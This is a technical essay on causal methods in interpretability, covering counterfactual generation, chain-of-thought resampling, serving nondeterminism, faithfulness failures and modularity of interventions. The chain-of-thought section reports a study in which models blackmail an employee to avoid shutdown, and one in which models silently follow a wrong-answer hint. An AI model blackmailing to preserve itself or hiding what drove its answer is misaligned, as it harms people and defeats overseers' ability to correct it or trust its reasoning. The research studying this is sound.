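Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise partly because the result does not depend on an arbitrary order of tokens. They also show that if a choice among more than two tokens works by adding independent, identically distributed noise to each logit, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. But treating the choice this way is a modelling assumption, which they justify by its long use in research on human decisions. Anyone who has recorded the software's actual sampling procedure and its random numbers can replay the draw exactly without this assumption.

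### Side effects of common interventions

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test how precise several popular interventions are. They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and generated the counterfactual continuation from the modified model. Most of the sentences were unrelated to the purpose of the intervention, so a precise intervention should have left them almost unchanged.

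MEMIT, which edits single facts in a model's weights, was the most precise, changing roughly 10–15% of the text by edit distance. The text changed more under steering, which shifts activations in a chosen direction, and under instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions. In one counterfactual from the instruction-tuned model, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player.

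The researchers also looked at sentences that an edit was supposed to affect. They had used MEMIT to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Of 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% had counterfactuals that placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one counterfactual, the Louvre was founded in 1108 by Pope Hadrian instead of in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre.

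Some of these changes are probably knock-on effects. Once one token differs, every later token is predicted from a different text, and small differences accumulate. Edit distance doesn't distinguish these effects from direct damage to unrelated knowledge.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that holding token-level noise fixed can preserve the wrong feature of a choice. For example, an agent in a text game might choose option 2, which is to hide from a bear. If option 2 in a second scene is to face a lion, token-level inference makes "2" more likely there, even though the first choice was cautious. They propose inferring the noise behind a higher-level description of the action instead, such as whether it was brave.

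They compared the methods on 250 short biographies, after steering GPT2-XL from male towards female subjects. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with theirs. Their method favours the original profession by design, so the improvement is smaller than it appears. If steering changes professions because the model associates them with gender, a method that holds the profession steady could hide that side effect. Which method is better depends on what the researcher wants to hold fixed.

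### Resampling chains of thought

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by asking about averages instead of single cases. This approach suits reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A researcher keeps the text up to some sentence, lets the model generate the rest many times, and compares how often each answer follows. This is a level-two experiment randomised by sampling noise.

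In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that laid out a plan had more. This result concerns only what the models wrote, so something like self-preservation could still affect the activations without appearing in the text.

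When a sentence is removed, the model often restates its idea later in other words. *Thought Branches* therefore counts how many times the researcher has to resample before the idea stops reappearing, which took only one to four attempts for self-preservation. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related difficulty, which is that the preceding text constrains some sentences so tightly that the replacement usually means the same thing. This is close to a violation of positivity, because the data contain few cases without the idea.

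Writing a replacement by hand avoids the shortage but may produce text that the model would never generate. In tests by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences against blackmail had little effect on the outcome. Model-generated sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

The same researchers also moved reasoning between prompts, much as activation patching moves activations. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the first few sentences of each chain after the same question without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small steps in the reasoning.

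An average effect doesn't show what caused the outcome in an individual case. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) compared 172 pairs of continuations, one from an agent's original reasoning history and one from a shortened version. Shortening the history reduced later reasoning by a median of 32%, but in some pairs the reasoning got longer. Any one of those increases could be due to the shortening or to random sampling.

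### Rounding errors in model serving

Software can remove the sampling noise by always choosing the most probable token. Users usually request this by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but some services ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but isn't affected by it, and that two runs on the same prompt differed in length by about 13%.

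Even where the setting works, outputs can vary because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 together and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

The order of additions can change from run to run because servers process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. A post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies varying server load as the main reason nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company got 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero. With software that adds in the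 same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Such software can reduce throughput by about a third.

Changing the hardware or batch size sometimes has a large effect on a model's accuracy. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. For one small reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. Most of the variation comes from near-ties between tokens. In one example, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so a tiny error could change which word was chosen and therefore the rest of the reasoning.

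Local models are easier to control. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a locally served model produced one or two distinct programs in 50 runs at temperature zero, while the hosted Mistral Medium produced 42 to 50, depending on the prompt format.

For exact counterfactuals, the batch is a second exogenous variable alongside the prompt. It can affect rounding in every layer at once, so the units do not have independent error terms. On a local machine, a researcher can keep the hardware, number format and batch size the same, and rerun the unmodified prompt as a check. If the logits match exactly, any change in the patched run comes from the patch. On a hosted service, the batch depends on other people's requests, so a small difference between two runs may not come from the intervention.

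## Causal faithfulness under determinism

Causal discovery algorithms work out which variables affect which others from data in fields such as biology and economics. Most of them assume causal faithfulness, which fails in a forward pass, so they may not correctly identify how units affect one another from recorded activations.

### d-separation

An exact definition of causal faithfulness needs a rule for reading independences off a graph. The standard rule, d-separation, concerns paths between variables, which may run along arrows in either direction. A collider is a variable where two arrows on a path meet, like Y in A → Y ← B. A path is open given a set of variables C if two conditions hold:

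1. Every variable along the path that is not a collider lies outside C.
2. Every collider on the path is in C or has a direct or indirect effect in C.

C d-separates two variables if no path between them is open.

The second condition is there because conditioning on a collider can make its causes dependent. Suppose that A and B are independent coin tosses and Y = A OR B. Knowing A alone would not help us predict B, but if we knew that A = 0 and Y = 1, we could deduce that B = 1.

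Under the causal Markov condition, d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data. Causal faithfulness is the converse condition, that if two sets of variables are independent given C, then C d-separates them. A graph that satisfies both conditions is a perfect map of the distribution.

### A chain with one deterministic step

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes the simplest failure of faithfulness. In the chain X → Y → Z, let Y be a function of X. Given X, Y is constant and therefore independent of Z. No conditioning set can block the arrow from Y to Z, so this independence violates faithfulness.

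For example, let X be the roll of a die, let Y be 1 if the roll is even and 0 otherwise, and let Z copy Y correctly 90% of the time. An algorithm that deletes an edge whenever it finds an independence will wrongly delete the edge between Y and Z, because they are independent given X. It will also correctly delete the edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. The resulting graph leaves Z unconnected, even though Z depends on Y.

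### Running the PC algorithm on the two-copy network

In the two-copy network, d-separation gives only two independences:

- A and B are independent given X.
- X and Y are independent given A and B together.

The recorded runs contain many more conditional independences than the graph implies. All four variables always have the same value, so once we know one of them, the other three are constant. Each of the six pairs is therefore independent given either or both of the remaining variables. This makes three conditional independences per pair and 18 in total, of which 16 do not follow from the graph. Without conditioning, every pair is perfectly correlated.

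The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard method of causal discovery. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and tests each pair for independence, using larger conditioning sets in each round. It draws these sets from the variables that still share an edge with one of the pair. In the order-independent version, deletions take effect only at the end of a round. With error-free tests, the two-copy network gives the following result:

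1. The algorithm connects all six pairs.
2. Round 0 tests each pair without conditioning. Every pair is dependent, so all six edges stay.
3. Round 1 tests each pair given one other variable. Every pair is independent given any third variable, so all six edges go.

The output is four unconnected variables. This graph implies that all four are independent of one another, which contradicts round 0.

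The original version of the algorithm deletes each edge immediately, which leaves fewer variables to condition on in later tests. If it goes through the pairs in the order of the dataset, it ends with only the edge between the last two variables. For the order X, A, B, Y, this is the edge between B and Y.

In a large network, a few units will rarely determine another unit exactly, so the early rounds would delete fewer edges. But each unit is still constant given all of its direct causes. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the same causes would still determine the unit. The proof that violations of faithfulness have measure zero is for linear systems with noise, so it doesn't apply here.

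Treating groups of units as single variables doesn't solve the problem either. Ninad and colleagues point out that faithfulness can hold between vector-valued variables even when the components within a vector are deterministically related, which is useful for climate data. In a forward pass, however, the relations between layers are also deterministic, because each layer is a function of what came before it.

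### Exclusive-or relations

Besides deterministic functions, *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2021) names exclusive-or relations and cancelling paths as sources of faithfulness violations. Both can occur in systems with a lot of noise.

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins, and let Y be their exclusive-or, except that noise flips it with some probability p below 1/2. Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the value of X1, and the same is true for X2. Every pair of variables is therefore independent, and the PC algorithm deletes every edge in round 0. The three variables are still jointly dependent, because the probability that all three are 1 is p/4 rather than the 1/8 that independence would imply.

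Even a researcher who detects the dependence may not be able to tell which variable is the effect. Without noise, each of the three variables is the exclusive-or of the other two, so the data look the same whichever one the system computes last.

This kind of violation depends on an exact balance. If X1 were 0 on 51% of runs, then without noise Y would be 1 on 49% of runs with X2 = 0 and on 51% of runs with X2 = 1. Such a balance would be a coincidence in nature, but researchers can easily create it when they design a set of prompts. Suppose half the statements in a dataset are true, and for both true and false statements, half the questions ask "Is it true that…" and half ask "Is it false that…". The correct answer is then statistically independent of whether the statement is true, even though changing whether the statement is true would always change the answer.

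### Cancelling paths

Marx and colleagues illustrate cancellation with Hesslow's 1976 example. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. If the two effects balance exactly, taking the pill is independent of thrombosis.

Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give a linear model in which the arithmetic is easy to follow. With N1, N2 and N3 as independent noise terms of variance 1, we can choose these coefficients:

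- X1 = N1
- X2 = 2 × X1 + N2
- X3 = −1 × X1 + 0.5 × X2 + N3

The direct effect of X1 on X3 is −1, and the effect through X2 is 2 × 0.5 = 1. These add up to zero, so substituting the equations into one another gives X3 = 0.5 × N2 + N3, which doesn't contain X1. But if we hold X2 at 0, raising X1 by one unit lowers X3 by one unit.

The data also suggest a wrong graph. X1 and X3 are independent but become dependent given X2, which usually indicates a collider. The PC algorithm therefore outputs X1 → X2 ← X3, which omits one arrow and reverses another. Marx and colleagues note that this kind of violation is undetectable, because the wrong graph fits the independences perfectly. In a neural network, the order of the layers would at least rule out the reversed arrow.

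Researchers disagree about whether such cancellations are common. Randomly chosen coefficients would almost never cancel exactly, but Andersen objected in 2013 that the coefficients in biological systems that maintain an equilibrium aren't random, since they tend to cluster around values that cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues make a similar argument about engineered and evolved systems. For instance, if gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, B may keep C stable when A changes.

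Training a neural network is also a form of selection. The loss depends on the total effect of a piece of information, so if that information makes the model's predictions worse whenever it reaches the output, training can reduce the loss by having a later layer subtract from the residual stream what an earlier layer added. Training could also weaken the earlier layer's contribution, and nothing in the process favours cancellation over this. Training also proceeds in finite steps on random batches of text, so exact cancellation seems unlikely. Approximate cancellation is more plausible, and it may hold on some prompts but not others.

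### D-separation

Determinism differs from the other two sources in that a researcher who knows which variables are deterministic can predict some of the extra independences. Geiger, Verma and Pearl proposed a rule for this in 1990, called D-separation with a capital D. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that it amounts to ordinary d-separation with a larger conditioning set:

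1. Start with the conditioning set C.
2. Add every endogenous variable whose direct causes are all in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
4. Apply d-separation with the enlarged set. If the set contains one of the two variables in question, they count as separated.

In the chain X → Y → Z, where X determines Y, conditioning on X adds Y to the conditioning set, so D-separation correctly implies that Y and Z are independent given X.

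In the two-copy network, conditioning on X adds A and B to the conditioning set, and then Y, so D-separation accounts for every independence given X. Conditioning on A alone adds nothing, even though X can be recovered from A. This is because the rule uses only the graph and the list of deterministic variables, not the functions. The table sorts all 18 independences by what explains them.

| Pair | Follow from d-separation | Added by D-separation | Follow from neither |
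|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | given X | given X and Y | given Y |
| X and Y | given A and B | none | given A; given B |
| A and Y | none | given X; given X and B | given B |
| B and Y | none | given X; given X and A | given A |
| X and A | none | none | given B; given Y; given B and Y |
| X and B | none | none | given A; given Y; given A and Y |

D-separation explains 7 of the 18 independences, up from 2. The other 11 arise because these particular functions are invertible on the two ordinary inputs.

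### Weaker faithfulness conditions

Other researchers have kept ordinary d-separation and looked for assumptions weaker than faithfulness. Marx and colleagues propose one that helps with exclusive-or relations. Roughly, it allows a variable to be independent of each of its neighbours separately, as long as it depends on some pair of variables jointly. The assumption doesn't help with the two-copy network, because A is constant given X and so independent of any pair.

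They also review several conditions that favor simpler graphs. Frugality requires the true graph to have as few arrows as the Markov condition allows. A weaker condition, SGS-minimality, requires only that removing any arrow from the true graph would violate the Markov condition. The two-copy network violates even this condition. If we delete the arrow from B to Y, the remaining graph still satisfies the Markov condition, because A alone predicts Y perfectly.

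Some discovery algorithms test for determinism directly. Yang and colleagues describe a version of the PC algorithm, which Lemeire and others developed in 2012, that checks whether two variables carry the same information about a third. In the two-copy network every pair does, so the check would detect a problem but provide no basis for choosing a graph. According to Yang and colleagues, this and similar methods can at best narrow the graph down to a class of equivalent ones.

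### Factored space models

Deterministic relations also appear whenever a researcher summarizes a network's state. A unit's activation and its layer's average activation are both functions of the layer's state. *Factored space models* uses the average to illustrate why no causal graph can handle such summaries properly.

Let X be a list of numbers, let Y be their mean, and let Z be Y plus independent noise. Three statements are true of these variables:

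- Given the mean, the list and Z are independent, because the individual numbers provide no further information about Z.
- Given the list, the mean and Z are independent, because the list fixes the mean.
- Z is not independent of the list and the mean taken together.

No graph on the three variables can represent all three statements. D-separation satisfies the intersection axiom, so the first two statements would imply that Z is separated from the list and the mean together, which contradicts the third.

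*Factored space models* adds that even D-separation does not cover this case. This seems wrong, at least under Mooij's definition. In the graph X → Y → Z, the list determines the mean, so the mean and Z are D-separated given the list. D-separation also gets the other two statements right. The two-copy network is a better example of what D-separation misses.

The proposed alternative to arrows is a factored space model, which describes each possible outcome as a combination of independent factors, much as the outcome of several coin tosses is a combination of the individual results. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

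Conditioning can link factors that were independent. If we toss two coins and learn that they match, the result of one reveals the other. The history of the first coin, given the match, therefore includes both coins. A history must include any factors that the condition links to those already in it. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if, for every value of the third, their histories given that value share no factor. The central theorem is that structural independence holds exactly when the two variables are independent given the third in every distribution that keeps the factors independent.

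In the example of the mean, the factors are the numbers in the list and the noise. Given the mean, the history of the list contains only numbers from the list, and the history of Z contains only the noise, so the two are independent. Given the list, the mean is constant and its history is empty. Without conditioning, Z shares factors with both the list and the mean.

The framework also handles the two-copy network, where X is the only factor. Given any one variable, the others are constant, so their histories are empty and all 18 independences follow. Without conditioning, every variable's history is {X}, which correctly implies that every pair is dependent. The factored space model is therefore a perfect map of the network, even though no graph is one.

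But the model gives very little information about how the network works. In this framework, one variable comes strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. X, A, B and Y all have the same history, so none comes before any other. If a prompt has several independent parts, a unit that depends on one part comes before an output that depends on that part and another, but the unit may still have no effect on the output.

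Interventions on internal units are also a problem for the framework. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), on which it builds, defines counterfactual changes as changes to factors. In the two-copy network, changing A from 1 to 0 in this way means changing X, so B and Y change as well. The model has no outcome in which A = 0 and B = 1, the state a researcher creates by overwriting A. *Factored space models* mentions interpretability as an interest but does not develop the application or offer a method for learning the factors from data.

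### Near-violations in finite samples

Even a system with independent noise in every variable may be hard to analyse if some dependences are weak. In the linear example above, changing the direct effect from −1 to −0.9 makes the cancellation inexact, so X1 and X3 no longer violate faithfulness. However, their correlation is only about 0.09, which a test on a sample of 100 would usually fail to detect.

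Researchers therefore study a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the graph allows to have a partial correlation larger than a threshold λ. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) estimated how often random nonlinear systems satisfy it. In sparse graphs with six variables, only about half of the distributions satisfied it for λ = 0.03, and about 20% for λ = 0.1. The share fell as the graphs became larger or denser.

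They also tested how well neural networks could recover causal graphs from simulated data. The conditions were favorable, with only five variables, fitted networks of the same form as those that generated the data, and a search over every possible graph. With 8,000 samples, the method still got almost a quarter of the edges wrong on average. It recovered 35 of the 90 graphs, compared with 34 at 2,500 samples, so collecting more data had almost stopped helping.

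The wrong test can also miss a dependence. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) gives an example in which X2 = N1 + N2 and X3 = N1 − N2 + N3. If the noise terms have equal variance, the contributions of N1 and N2 to the covariance cancel, so X2 and X3 are uncorrelated. They are still dependent if the noise is not normally distributed. A researcher who looks only at correlations between activations could miss a relationship like this.

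*When Dependence Disappears* argues that near-violations of faithfulness arise in nonlinear dynamical systems even when coefficients are not finely tuned. In its main example, the number of predators affects prey growth in one direction while the ecosystem is collapsing and in the opposite direction while it is recovering. If the system spends equal time in both phases, the two effects roughly cancel in the pooled data.

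The opposite effects in the two phases must roughly balance to cancel in the average. If they are equally strong but the system spends 80% of its time in one phase, 60% of the effect remains. When the predator variable has only two values and the phases are equally common, the example becomes an exclusive-or relation. Still, an effect that changes sign can be hard to see in an average. This could easily happen in a neural network, where a unit may raise a token's logit on some prompts and lower it on others. A researcher who knows what reverses the effect could make the dependence visible again by separating the prompts accordingly.

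Simulations have so far focused on milder violations of faithfulness. For example, the benchmark *TCD-Arena* (2026) tests time-series causal discovery methods on partially cancelling paths, but leaves deterministic and exclusive-or relations for future work.

### Finding arrows by experiment

Unlike researchers in most sciences, those who study neural networks know the true causal graph, so they can test faithfulness and see that it fails. Independence tests on recorded activations therefore can't reliably recover the graph, and independence between two units is not evidence that neither affects the other. Larger datasets would make the tests more accurate but would not solve this problem, because the tests would still confirm the independences that come from determinism.

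Mazaheri and colleagues prove that interventions, which fix the values of variables, can recover the whole graph under a much weaker assumption than faithfulness. They assume only that intervening on a variable changes every direct effect that it reaches by no other path. This assumption allows paths to cancel, because it covers only effects that have no second path to cancel the first.

In the two-copy network, this method works if each intervention sets a variable to 1. Setting A to 1 makes Y equal 1 in every run instead of half of them, which reveals the arrow from A to Y. To show that X has no direct arrow to Y, the researcher has to control three variables at once, fixing A and B while changing X. If each intervention sets a variable to 0, however, the assumption fails because B still copies X, so setting A to 0 does not reveal the arrow from A to Y.

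Researchers who have the network's code can overwrite a unit and measure the effect on the output. They do not need to use a statistical independence to infer that a causal arrow is absent, so the failure of causal faithfulness does not affect such experiments.

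## Modularity: changing one part and leaving the rest

Researchers who overwrite a unit and measure the effect assume modularity, meaning that the rest of the network keeps working as before. Philosophers disagree about whether every causal system is modular, and part of their dispute concerns noise, which a forward pass does not have.

### From modularity to the Markov condition

In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects is committed to the causal Markov condition. In their account, each equation in a causal model describes a separate mechanism, and a system is modular if an intervention on one variable disrupts only the equation for that variable. Setting X in a modular system can therefore change only X and its effects.

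For a variable X that does not cause Y, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By modularity, an intervention on X does not change the distribution of Y.
2. Among cases in which X's direct causes have the same values, any remaining variation in X comes from its error term.
3. If this error term affects other variables only through X, and is independent of the other error terms, it works like an intervention on X.
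4. The remaining variation in X is therefore unrelated to Y, as the Markov condition requires.

Steps 2 and 3 need every variable to have its own source of noise. The units in a forward pass have none, so the natural experiment in step 3 never happens. The Markov condition still holds in a forward pass, and modularity can hold too, since it concerns what would happen under an intervention. But without noise, the argument no longer connects the two conditions.

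*Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) finds the argument from modularity to the Markov condition invalid even for noisy systems, partly because it considers variables in pairs. For example, suppose three fair coins always land with an even number of heads, and none affects another. Any two are independent, and forcing one to be heads leaves each of the others with a 50% chance of heads. Modularity therefore holds for every pair, but the Markov condition fails because the first two coins together determine the third.

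### Cartwright's toaster

Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many deterministic causal systems are not modular. She distinguishes two senses of modularity. In Pearl's sense, another system could exist with the same laws, except for a new law that fixes the value of a given variable. In the second sense, each effect has its own cause, which can set it to any value, whatever values the other variables take.

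Her main example is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves, pushing the rack open and breaking the circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, even though the two are bolted together and nothing can move the rack without moving the lever.

Hausman replies that the rack's movement depends on the bolts as well as the lever, so the bolts could count as the movement's own special cause. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of the design, so they are always in place in toasters that match it and never vary. Including faulty toasters from the factory would add some variation, but nothing guarantees that faults in different parts are independent. She also points out that if every causal system had to be modular in the second sense, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

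A forward pass supports Cartwright's argument against the second sense of modularity. In the two-copy network, A and B both get their values from X and neither has a cause of its own, yet A affects Y. The network is still modular in the first sense, because a researcher can replace the equation for A in the code.

Cartwright also argues that researchers can manage without modularity if they know enough about the other routes to the effect. Suppose the output were A + B, and raising X from 0 to 1 raised it by 2. A researcher who knew that B contributed 1 of that increase could attribute the rest to A. This is correct, but in a network where thousands of units depend on the same prompt, it is hard to see how anyone would learn the other contributions without intervening.

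Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument and offered a reconstruction. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, they added that violations of the condition conflict with the common expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. Cartwright's (2009) chapter, *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, rejects all three parts of their position, as its title suggests. The dispute matters less for neural networks than elsewhere, because researchers can directly examine what an intervention leaves unchanged.

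### Overwriting a unit

Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as one that sets a variable to a constant. Overwriting an activation is a hard intervention, and it leaves every weight in the network unchanged.

Changing an activation may change values downstream, but this does not violate modularity because later layers still apply the same functions to their new inputs. This is true even when later layers compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair.

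Cartwright's other worry about modularity does not apply to neural networks. People sometimes describe each variable's special cause as a switch that is normally off, and she asks why such switches should have probability distributions at all, let alone independent ones. In a network, the switch is the line of code that overwrites an activation. The researcher decides how often to turn it on and can randomise each switch separately.

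Editing weights is less modular than overwriting activations. A transformer uses the same attention head at every position in the text, so changing the head's weights changes its computation at every position. Some models, including GPT-2, also use one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to produce the logits, so editing that matrix changes both steps. Overwriting the head's output at one position directly changes only that output.

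### Testing a patch against Woodward's conditions

Modularity concerns the system, whereas Woodward's four conditions concern the intervention. In the two-copy network, we can check them for a patch that copies A's value from a source run into a base run:

1. The patch must be the only cause of A. This holds within the base run, because the code discards the value that A would have computed from X.
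2. The patch must not affect Y by a route that bypasses A. This holds because the code writes to A and nothing else.
3. Nothing that causes the patch may affect Y by a route that bypasses A. Whether this holds depends on how the researcher chooses the source input.
4. The patch must leave the other causes of Y as they were. This holds because B still copies X, which the researcher can confirm by recording B.

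The third condition holds if the researcher draws source inputs at random, independently of the base inputs. But researchers often match the two, for example by changing one name in the base prompt to make the source prompt. The base prompt then determines the patched value and also affects the output through the rest of the network. This violates the condition, just as setting a barometer's needle based on the current air pressure would.

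To match inputs in the two-copy network, we can always use the opposite input as the source:

| Base input X | Patched A | B | Y with the patch | Y without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing each patched run with the unpatched run on the same input gives an effect of 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. Their average, 1/2, is the correct average effect of A. Y is 1 in both patched runs, although A is 1 in one and 0 in the other. This doesn't show that A has no effect, because B also differs between the two runs.

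Matched prompts are therefore safe as long as each comparison keeps the base prompt fixed, as Woodward's definition of an effect requires, but it is not safe to pool the patched runs and correlate the patched values with the outputs. Matching also weakens the first condition, because A still depends on the prompt, but only through the patch. Over the whole set of prompts, the matched design replaces the equation A = X with A = 1 − X. Geiger and colleagues call replacing one function with another a soft intervention. The average result describes this new function, so it may differ from the result of fixing A at any one value.

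The second condition can also fail if the claim is about a property of the text rather than an activation. Suppose a researcher patches in a vector from a negative film review to test whether the model uses sentiment. The vector may also carry the film's genre, which could affect the output by a route that bypasses sentiment. Cartwright notes that medical researchers handle placebo effects, a similar problem, by giving the control group an inert treatment rather than looking for a purer way to deliver the drug. The equivalent control would be a patch from a review with the same sentiment and a different genre. Any change in the output would then have to come from something other than sentiment.

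Woodward's conditions require an intervention to have a suitable causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Reutlinger's rival proposal, in which a variable takes a new value through a "miracle", a small local exception to the laws. Overwriting an activation resembles such a miracle because the value changes without any change upstream. The two accounts give the same answer for a single prompt. Woodward's third condition is still useful when researchers compare different prompts because it helps identify the problem with matched inputs.

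### Ambiguous interventions

Modularity holds for units because the code has a separate function for each one. It can fail for quantities that researchers define from those units. Let S = A + B, and change the output of the two-copy network to Y = A. If X = 0, then A, B and S are all 0. There are two ways to set S to 1 while keeping A and B at 0 or 1:

- Setting A to 1 and leaving B at 0 gives Y = 1.
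- Setting B to 1 and leaving A at 0 gives Y = 0.

The instruction "set S to 1" therefore has no single result. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this problem with an invented example about cholesterol. HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it. Each is low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one is high. If a treatment makes the total medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the risk of heart disease is 10%. If it does so by lowering HDL and raising LDL, the risk is 80%.

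In their example, the overall risk is about 48%, so a medium total could greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk. Among people whose total is medium without treatment, the risk is about 61%, which matches neither result. A randomised trial of one drug would give a clear answer, but its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might do the opposite.

Spirtes and Scheines suggest more honest answers, such as reporting the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the different ways of reaching the target, or answering "can't tell". They also note that the ambiguity would be harmless if the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, because every way of reaching a medium total would then have the same effect, which they call determinate. The effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone would still be ambiguous.

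The two-copy network's original output, "A or B", is determinate in this sense, because S = 1 gives Y = 1 whichever unit is on. Ordinary runs can't distinguish this network from the one with Y = A, because S is never 1 in them.

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward makes determinacy a condition for causation by higher-level variables. A gas can have the same temperature with many different arrangements of its molecules, and temperature counts as a cause of an effect only if all or almost all of those arrangements would produce that effect. For an interpretability researcher, this means giving a summary variable the same value in several different ways and checking that the output is the same each time, because a single successful patch does not establish determinacy.

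### Which variables can be set separately

Woodward also proposes a test for the list of variables, called independent fixability. It must be possible to set the variables to any combination of their values. A list that contains A, B and their sum S fails, because nobody can set S to 1 while setting A and B to 0.

Using such a list can hide real causes. In the network with Y = A, a researcher might try to isolate A's effect by holding B and S fixed. A then can't change, so the test would miss the only direct cause of Y. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that a similar mistake about what to hold fixed underlies a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind, which claims that mental states can't cause behaviour because the brain states that realise them already do. By the same reasoning, if nothing changes when every neuron that composes a feature is held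 fixed, that doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

The simplest remedy is to remove variables until the rest are independent. A researcher can study A and B, or S and B, but should not treat all three as separate causes. This requires checking the list for variables defined in terms of others before running any experiments, and giving up some convenient descriptions.

Attention weights fail the test because they must sum to 1. Suppose that a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their contents along some direction are 10, 2 and 5. The head's output in that direction is 6.6. There are several ways to raise the third weight to 0.5:

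| Change to the other weights | New weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.3 from the first | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Take 0.3 from the second | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Reduce both in proportion | 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Leave both alone | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 8.1 |

Attending more to the third token raises the output in two of these cases and lowers it in the other two. The last case is possible in code, but its weights sum to 1.3, and softmax weights always sum to 1. A researcher can avoid choosing among the cases by intervening on the scores that the head computes before the softmax. Those scores can vary separately, and raising one always reduces the other tokens' weights in proportion.

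The residual stream is less straightforward because it is both a sum and a stored value. If a researcher overwrites the stream at one position after layer 10, layer 11 reads the new value, and the earlier contributions to the sum don't change. This intervention is unambiguous, but the stream no longer equals the sum of those contributions, so adding up the outputs of earlier heads to explain its contents would give the wrong total.

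A researcher could also produce the same value after layer 10 by changing what a head in layer 3 contributed. The layers in between would take the altered stream as input, and their heads could carry the change to later positions. The final output might therefore differ from the result of overwriting the stream directly, even though the stream has the same value after layer 10. Researchers who describe "changing the residual stream" therefore have to specify where they made the change.

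### Models with constraints

Removing variables is inconvenient if the researcher wants to discuss a total and its parts together. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) keeps all the variables and adds a list of permitted combinations of values. The model has equations for causal relations and constraints for relations that hold by definition. A variable such as S needs no equation, because the constraint S = A + B determines it.

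An intervention must now satisfy both. If X = 0, the equations keep A and B at 0, so setting S to 1 has no solution. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, which lets it take whatever value the constraints require. With A and B limited to 0 and 1, the possibilities are:

| Variables disconnected when S = 1 | A and B | Y, if Y = A | Y, if Y = A or B |
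|---|---|---|---|
| None | no solution | none | none |
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | either pair | 0 or 1 | 1 |

If both variables are disconnected, the intervention is ambiguous. A claim about its result counts as true only if it holds in every solution, so "Y = 1" is true only in the last column. Researchers using the framework must state both which quantity they want to set and which parts of the network adjust to the change.

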